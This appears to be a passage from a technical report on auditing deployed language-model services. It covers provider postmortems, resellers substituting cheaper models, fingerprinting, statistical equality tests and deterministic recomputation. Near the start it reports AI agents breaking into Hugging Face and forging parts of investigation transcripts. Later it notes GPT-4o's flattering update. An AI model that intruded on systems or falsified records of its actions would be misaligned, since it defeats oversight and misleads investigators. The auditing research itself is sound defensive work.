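An honest provider can also cause errors by changing the model after someone has fitted the probe. Heidari and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning considerably altered the test-versus-real direction in the two Olmo models. Its cosine similarity with the base model's direction (1 if identical) was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Later training stages barely changed it. However, a model's behaviour can change even when the direction is stable. Kadadekar found quantised models that had largely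 stopped refusing harmful requests while their refusal direction stayed almost the same.

Even investigators working inside a company may lack access to the model they need to examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better forgeries. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers, so the investigators could not rerun the model and compare its activations with what the agents had written.

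## Observations of deployed services

METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI, but most people who depend on a live service have only its answers, some metadata and whatever the provider publishes. Users, providers and outside researchers have still documented failures on each of the identity, execution and conduct questions. The most detailed accounts are postmortems, reports in which a provider's engineers explain a fault after repairing it.

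### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Two of them were execution failures. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

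The other execution fault was harder to find. Before sampling, Anthropic's software keeps only the most likely tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. To do this quickly on TPUs, the software used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and the software drops the first, it picks the second 73% of the time and the third 27%.

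Anthropic had noticed a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding the compiler bug. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could disappear when debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

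The remaining fault is better described as an identity failure, because it sent requests to the wrong configuration. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others. On Google's cloud platform, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a tester there would almost certainly have missed it. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platforms by 16 September.

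Anthropic's routine evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its benchmark answers could still be correct, and the scores were noisy. The misrouting was also rare at first. At a rate of 0.8%, there is a 45% chance that none of 100 independent test prompts reaches the wrong servers. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

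Anthropic blames the decline on infrastructure bugs alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers cannot check either statement or the percentages in the postmortem.

### Later faults in coding agents

In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that it was getting worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI's Codex team investigated and found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in evaluations, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made some answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The software that passes requests to the model had also begun adding two newline characters to the prompt, which the team concluded did no harm.

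Part of the decline came from how people used the product. When a session grows too long, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. This happened in a growing share of sessions, and accuracy fell with each summary. Users could therefore get worse results even if the model had not changed.

The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are settings that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent on-off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations. Auditors could not test them all, so they have to know which combination is running.

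Anthropic had further trouble in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they objected.
- On 26 March it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
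- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which scores fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The first and third were deliberate configuration changes, which bear on the identity question. The second was an execution failure, because the software did something its designers had not intended. It went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

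The public API and the servers that run the model were unaffected. A verifier who sent test prompts through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse answers. The verifier has to test the product people use, including its system prompt and its handling of long sessions.

### Kimi K2 on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can sell access to the model, and customers may assume that every vendor's version behaves alike. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested whether this was true of its open-weight model Kimi K2. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares vendors on tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to have other software run a search or a calculation. A call with a missing field or the wrong format usually fails, so errors are easy to count.

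The test sends the same prompts to a vendor and to Moonshot's own API. It records how often the model calls a tool and how many of those calls have a valid format. According to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, an early version used 4,000 requests and combined the results into a score for similarity to the official API. Some vendors scored only 61–72%.

These scores come from the Euclidean distance between the vendor's totals and Moonshot's, so they do not mean that 28–39% of the answers differed. A vendor could match every total and still call tools on different requests. A later version measures agreement on when to call a tool with an F1 score, which combines the share of the vendor's calls that the official model also made with the share of the official model's calls that the vendor also made. Even a perfect copy would fall short of full agreement, because Moonshot ran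 its November 2025 test at a temperature of 1, where answers vary by chance.

A low score shows that a vendor's service behaves differently, but not why. The vendor may have quantised the weights, or may be running the original weights with faulty software. Moonshot observed significant differences between open-source serving programs as well as between vendors, which makes software a likely cause in at least some cases. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one engineer's attempt to debug Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, a popular serving program. The engineer wanted to match Moonshot's endpoints, which had made thousands of calls without a format error.

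Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K2, so it competes with the vendors it grades, but it has published the tool, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer set of tests that includes long mathematical answers, meant to expose quantisation damage and errors in stored intermediate values that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot now lets vendors test models before release and plans a public leaderboard. This should help vendors who want to find their mistakes, but it is less effective against vendors who cheat, because they can recognise public prompts.

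### GPT-4o and Grok

A model can also change on its original host. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. Users could not tell which version was answering them, and researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier did not know if their results still applied.

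OpenAI's service ran a new configuration under an old name, and that configuration behaved badly. Nothing suggests that the servers computed its answers wrongly. Users noticed because flattery is easy to see in ordinary conversation. If the update had instead made the model slightly more willing to help with a rare kind of harmful request, few users would have had reason to complain.

After reports in December 2025 of sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that neither the version that failed nor the remedy has been identified, so regulators cannot run the same prompts on both to confirm that the remedy worked.

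### OpenAI's configuration strings

A provider could avoid some of this confusion by labelling each answer with the configuration that produced it. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field appears to do this, and Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it gives a stable reference. They collected 69,600 fingerprint strings, 11,600 for each of six model names, in batches of 100 identical requests. All requests came from one US account at one network address, so any variation under a given name had to come from OpenAI's side.

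| Model name | Share of the commonest string | Different strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

If an auditor compared the string recorded during a test with the string on a later answer, a mismatch would provide almost no information. Even for the name with the most stable strings, two answers picked at random from the two months would have different strings at least 81% of the time.

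The strings carry some information about the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 strings with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the name points to that snapshot. The undated gpt-4.1 shared 156 strings with its dated version. The May and November 2024 snapshots of gpt-4o shared no strings with any other name. One plausible explanation is that each string depends on both the model and details of the software or hardware serving it, and that those details cause most of the variation.

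OpenAI has not documented exactly what the string means, so this remains a guess, and the variation does not show that OpenAI changed any weights. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API, so customers who move to that API no longer receive it.

### An audit of resellers

Providers have the strongest motive to substitute a cheaper model when they sell access to another company's model and customers cannot see where their requests go. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied such services, which it calls shadow APIs. They resell models like GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable, without documenting how they obtain access. The researchers found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by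 the time the researchers wrote the paper.

The researchers tested three resellers in depth between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, and the researchers compared all 24 endpoints with the official API on identical prompts. The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. On a legal reasoning test, the resold versions of the same model scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than the official one. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official version. Other endpoints did much better, and one reseller averaged only 2.64 points below the official API in mathematics and science.

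The differences extend to safety tests. One attack disguises a harmful request by reversing its text. Under this attack, answers from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness, while those from resold versions averaged about 0.67, so a researcher who ran the test through a reseller would have thought the official model safer than it is.

Poor scores alone do not prove substitution. Zhang and colleagues looked for it with LLMmap, a program that compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models and identifies the closest match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had built, three honest and three not. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and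 missed substitutions in 5%. If the 3% rate held for the resellers, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than the 11 mismatches found.

The evidence for individual endpoints varies in strength. One of the most convincing cases is a reseller's GPT-4o mini, whose answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A separate statistical test also distinguished its answers from the official model's in mathematics and science, and its mathematics score was much lower than the official model's. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, close to the official GPT-4o mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% in mathematics, compared with the official model's 14.44%. A customer who tested the service only on science questions could easily have missed the swap.

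The evidence is less clear for the GPT-5 sold by two resellers. LLMmap matched both endpoints to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, but they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. I would expect a model of that size to do far worse. The resellers may have sent different questions to different models, or the match may be wrong. LLMmap returns the closest model in its database even when none is close, and both endpoints were much further from GLM-4-9B than the official GPT-5 was from its own reference.

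In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In two others, requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model got answers resembling its non-reasoning model. If the matches are right, all of these are identity failures, but they don't all mean the customer received something worse.

The audit found no evidence of substitution in the case with the largest performance gap. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, even though its medical score had fallen by nearly 47 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the real model with reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. That explanation is uncertain, because the separate statistical test found no difference in the model's answers to AIME problems, where weaker reasoning should be easy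 to see. A customer who had confirmed the model's identity would still have received many wrong medical answers.

Across the 24 endpoints, an endpoint's price relative to the official price did not predict how much its accuracy fell, although a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

### Failures nobody has detected

None of this evidence shows how common undetected failures are. Postmortems cover only faults that somebody noticed, the provider traced and the company decided to publish. If each fault has a probability q of getting through all three stages, then for every n published faults there are on average about

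n(1 − q)/q

that remain unknown to the public. For Anthropic's three faults of 2025, that would be three more if q is one half and 27 more if q is one tenth. Nobody knows q, and it surely differs between kinds of fault. Stray Thai characters in an English answer attract complaints within days. A small fall in the refusal rate for one kind of request might never attract any.

Complaints can also overstate a problem. Many Codex users believed the service had declined, but OpenAI found only small faults and a change in how people used it. The number of complaints is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of real failures.

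The reseller audit comes closer to measuring a rate, because the researchers tested every endpoint in their sample and estimated how often their method errs. Correcting the observed 45.83% for both kinds of error gives

(0.4583 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.05) ≈ 0.47

so missed substitutions would barely change the result, provided that the error rates from the test endpoints apply to the resellers. They may not, since a reseller's hidden system prompt could alter the answers enough to confuse LLMmap.

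The sample is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues chose the three resellers for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and do not extend the findings to the other 14. They also left out official APIs, cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses where it sends requests. Other researchers have since fingerprinted models on OpenRouter from one-word answers. A rate of 47% among three undocumented resellers is almost no evidence of how often a major developer serves the wrong configuration. Even a reseller that passes an audit can switch models the next day.

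## Experiments on identifying a model from its outputs

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to audit resellers, but they acknowledge that a match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it. Other researchers have measured how much text a verifier needs to identify a model, and which changes to a model are too small to detect from its outputs.

### Testing whether two distributions are equal

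For given sampling settings, let P(y|x) be the probability that a reference implementation, a copy run on equipment the verifier trusts, gives answer y to prompt x. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the service gives it. The null hypothesis is

P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt x in the test and every answer y

The verifier has to test this hypothesis with samples from the two distributions. The significance level is the rate of false alarms that the verifier accepts, often 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

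Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this way of auditing language model APIs. The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so even a two-token answer has about 16 billion possible forms. Two samples of longer answers may not contain a single exact repeat. Gao and colleagues therefore count partial matches, using a function called a kernel:

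k(y, z) = the number of positions at which answers y and z have the same token

They then estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average. If the distributions are equal, a reference answer matches a served answer as often as it matches another reference answer, and the MMD is zero.

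Suppose a prompt asks for a vehicle in two words, and the verifier collects four answers from each side. The reference gives "red car" three times and "blue car" once, while the service gives "red car" once and "blue car" three times. Each side's four answers form six pairs, of which three match in both words and three match only in "car", an average of 1.5 matching words. Of the 16 pairs that take one answer from each side, six match in both words and ten match only in "car", an average of 1.375. The estimate is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1.375 = 0.25.

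A permutation test shows whether 0.25 is surprising. The verifier pools all eight answers, splits them at random into two groups of four, and recalculates the MMD. If both sides have the same distribution, the original grouping is one of these random splits. There are 70 possible splits, and 34 of them give 0.25 or more. The p-value is therefore 34/70, or 0.49, and the verifier has no grounds for suspicion. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, fewer than one split in 10,000 would give a difference this large.

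Counting matches position by position can miss differences between models. If one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability and another answers "red bus" or "blue car", both models use each word equally often in each position, and the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only exact matches of whole answers would eventually detect this difference, but Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more samples in practice. Exact matching works better when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tools an agent chooses in prepared situations.

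### The first audit of Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had five models continue passages from Wikipedia, with 25 prompts in each test, up to 50 tokens per answer and a temperature of 1. The altered versions had quantised weights or a watermark, a statistical pattern added to the text so that its origin can be recognised. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

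The test also had more than 50% power to detect that a Llama model had been fine-tuned for a single pass on 1,000 examples. This was true even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning on one subject had changed the model's answers on another. Replacing the model altogether was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test distinguished every pair with 100% power, except pairs within the Llama family, where power could fall to about 75%.

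In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

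An auditor cannot tell from a failed test what the company changed or whether the answers got worse. On a coding benchmark, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the distribution, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers did not share the results with any audited provider before publication. They also released the code so that others could repeat the audit.

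### Quantised copies and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well several such methods detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper version of the same model. Sun and colleagues (2025) had trained a text classifier that could tell which of five models wrote a chat response 97% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used classifiers to distinguish a model from its quantised copy, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

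Benchmark scores also did little to distinguish quantised models from full-precision ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, with 33.21% against 29.55%. Llama 3 8B's mathematics score fell from 20.43% to 15.24% when quantised, so benchmarks can sometimes detect the change. But a provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can blame a low score on that setting.

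Simpler checks failed too. Asking a model for its name does not distinguish between versions of it with different sizes or number formats, and a provider can dictate the answer in the system prompt. Cai and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two models. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly, because of differences in software and in how chips add numbers.

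The equality test lost its power when the provider substituted only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate when no answers were substituted.

Partial substitution is hard to detect because the MMD is a squared distance between the average features of two sets of answers. If a share q of the served answers comes from a substitute, the average moves only q of the way towards the substitute's average, so the squared distance is q² of what it would be under complete substitution. At q = 0.2 it is 4%, and the verifier needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution. The provider also saves less money by substituting less, so a test that makes large-scale substitution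 risky still has some value.

On smaller models, the test's power against 8-bit copies stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results against 8-bit weights. Later experiments with a different test were closer to the low result, so a verifier should not count on detecting 8-bit quantisation from text.

### When the service reveals probabilities

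Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These contain much more information than the tokens alone. If quantisation lowers a token's probability from 60% to 58%, one log probability can reveal the change, while a verifier who sees only text needs thousands of answers to notice it.

Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities were the strongest evidence available from software, but the values varied between chips and between versions of the serving programs even when the weights were the same. They conclude that this variation makes the method unworkable in production, and they recommend protected hardware instead. Providers can also withhold log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them.

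The same paper reports more promising results for monitoring an endpoint over time. The researchers detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning by repeatedly requesting one token and averaging out the noise. The two findings are compatible because Cai and colleagues compared a service with a copy running on other equipment, whereas an endpoint's earlier answers usually come from similar equipment, which leaves less irrelevant variation to hide a change.

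Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. They search for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. Suppose an update raises the logit of one of these tokens by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to only 52.5%. At a temperature of 0.1 it rises to 73%, and at 0.01 to more than 99.99%, so a few short answers are enough to detect the update. They found border inputs easily for most of the endpoints they tried. Their method performed about as well as the best ones that use log probabilities, and cost 30 times less than existing methods.

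### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The verifier can therefore use ordinary questions and never repeat one, which makes the test harder for a provider to recognise. It works as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the service once, and to a local reference model 100 times.
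2. Score each of the 101 answers. At every position, the reference model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.
3. Calculate the share of reference answers with a lower score than the served answer, splitting ties at random. Call this share r.
4. Repeat for many prompts and check whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

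If the service runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 others, so r follows a uniform distribution. If the service runs a cruder version that more often picks unlikely tokens, too many values will be close to 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

where n is the number of prompts and r_(i) is the i-th smallest value of r. For four prompts with evenly spaced values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the sum is zero and ω² is about 0.02. If all four values were 0.9, it would be about 0.97. The verifier rejects the null hypothesis if a uniform distribution would give so large a value less than 5% of the time.

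Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, giving each test 100 answers from the service. They varied the share of substituted answers from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. If a test cannot detect a change, its average power is about 0.05, the false-alarm rate.

| What the service ran instead | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
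| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests reliably detected a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safeguards. Neither could distinguish 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral from the originals, even with prompts about mathematics and programming. These experiments cannot show whether the copies behave so much like the originals that the difference rarely matters, because they used only ordinary prompts and short answers. Quantisation can weaken refusals in particular, so a verifier who cares about refusals needs to include harmful requests among the test prompts.

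On live services, the rank-based test flagged the Llama model at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in more than 96% of trials. The MMD test flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial, but the rank-based test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's detection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

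The rank-based test requires a complete local copy of the model, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider who knows how it works and sends only the risky prompts to the real model. *DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests compare whole distributions, whereas a verifier who knows the random seed can check individual tokens.

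### One-word fingerprints

For closed models, a verifier can use a fingerprint, which is a short summary of a model's outputs, taken from the developer's own API. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) builds one using the well-known fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often and Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often.

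In July 2026 Bruckner put ten such tasks, including random colours, cities and coin flips, to 165 models on OpenRouter in four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations 30 times. The whole study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. To compare two models, Bruckner calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers to each task and averaged the results:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

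With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.140 rather than 0, because small samples vary by chance. The median distance between different models was 0.463.

A verifier accepts an endpoint's claimed identity if the endpoint's distance from the reference is below some threshold. With a higher threshold, the verifier rejects fewer genuine endpoints but accepts more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine endpoints rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one.

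The probability that an endpoint rejected at that threshold serves a substituted model depends on how common substitution is. If 1 in 100 endpoints serves a substituted model, only about 11% of rejections will be correct. If 47% do, as the corrected figure for the three resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests, about 92% will be correct. A verifier checking reputable providers would therefore need a second test before accusing any of them.

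The 7.3% is also favourable because both halves of each model's answers came from the same mix of hosts. When Bruckner compared the same model at different hosts, the median distance rose to 0.227 and the AUC for verification fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 host pairs were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Those hosts may have quantised the weights or served an outdated version, but the distances alone cannot show which.

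The fingerprints also partly reflect a model's ancestry. For 59.5% of the models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same documented family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own flagship model, and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The distance between them was 0.141, almost exactly the typical distance between two samples from one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and does not accuse the company of fraud. Among more than 13,000 pairs of models, a few unrelated ones might be close by chance, so a longer test on different prompts would be a sensible next step.

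The fingerprint also doesn't always show which model another was built from. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models was built from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint was closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama model's. The method excludes models that always reason before answering, including some of the most capable commercial systems, because their answers don't come directly from a single pass through the network. Bruckner argues that a provider would struggle to recognise such everyday questions because a verifier can reword them endlessly, but leaves an experiment on rewording to future work.

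Researchers are still refining the idea. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) asks for a series of integers in one response and uses their order as well as their frequency. *DistDNA* (2026) describes each model by its distribution of full responses to a shared set of prompts, then looks for the nearest known reference.

### Different models and small changes

Different models are easier to tell apart than two versions of one model because their answers differ more. The number of samples a test needs grows with the inverse square of that difference. Suppose one model answers "blue" to a question about colours 50% of the time and another 90% of the time. About 20 answers from each model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If quantisation moves the figure from 50% to 51%, the same test needs about 39,000 answers from each version. Border inputs help because, with them,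 a small change in the logits produces a large change in the answers.

With enough samples, a test for exact equality would reject almost every service, because even honest hosts differ slightly in their chips and software. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept, as in Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity, which includes a tolerance ε. If two honest hosts differ from each other more than an 8-bit copy differs from the original, no threshold on the size of the difference can separate quantisation from ordinary variation.

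A customer who suspects a reseller of swapping GPT-5 for a small open model needs only a fingerprint that identifies the model and stays the same after minor updates. An auditor who wants to reuse the results of a refusal test needs a test that detects quantisation, fine-tuning and new system prompts. *FLIPS* (2026) proposes that regulators save money by recognising models whose audit results they already have. Reusing those results works when all versions of the model share them, but it would be risky for refusals, which can differ between versions.

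Outsiders usually have no reference for a closed model except the developer's own API. They can use it to expose a dishonest reseller, but they cannot check the developer in the same way. An auditor who saved many answers during the original tests can compare them with new ones to find out whether the service has changed. A difference may come only from a move to new chips, so the auditor would have to repeat the safety tests or ask the developer for evidence of what changed.

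## Recomputing a model's answers on a trusted machine

A verifier who has a copy of the weights can run a prompt on a trusted machine and check whether the result matches the service's answer. With the same weights, prompt, settings and random seed, the two answers should be identical. In practice they often differ even when the provider is honest, so the verifier needs a way to separate harmless differences from those that suggest the model or settings were changed.

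### Why honest reruns differ

Computers hold a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real formats keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

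A model's answers can differ between runs because the chip adds numbers in a different order, and the order changes mainly because the batch size does. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a chip, divides its sums among the chip's cores according to the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests. Different software versions also use different kernels, and different types of chip group their additions differently. Thinking Machines Lab found that a more commonly cited cause, cores finishing at unpredictable times and having their results added in a random order, is rarely responsible. Few operations in a language model work that way, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

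The researchers asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

They then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. The new matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than the standard one. The whole system slowed down more, and a server that had taken 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds, or 42 with an improved kernel for attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible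 RL Training* (2025) describes work that built on these kernels in SGLang, a widely used serving program. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead from its own batch-invariant kernels, so much of the early slowdown probably came from unoptimised code.

If the provider and the verifier both use such kernels on the same type of chip with the same software, the verifier only has to check that the answers are equal. Many providers use several types of chip and write their own kernels, so a verifier usually has to tolerate some numerical differences.

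### Checking tokens with a shared seed

*DiFR*, a November 2025 paper by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, introduces Token-DiFR, a method that removes most of the randomness from the comparison. It relies on the way many serving programs sample. These programs add separate random noise to every token's logit and pick the token with the highest total, instead of drawing one number between 0 and 1. The noise for each token, called Gumbel noise, is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. It gives every token exactly the same probability as the usual formula. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise.

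The check works as follows:

1. The provider answers a prompt using an agreed seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the reference model together and gets the logits for every position in one pass. Reading an answer this way is typically three to five times faster than writing it.
3. At each position, the verifier regenerates the noise g and calculates a total for every token i from its logit ℓ, using the temperature T: z_i = ℓ_i + T g_i.
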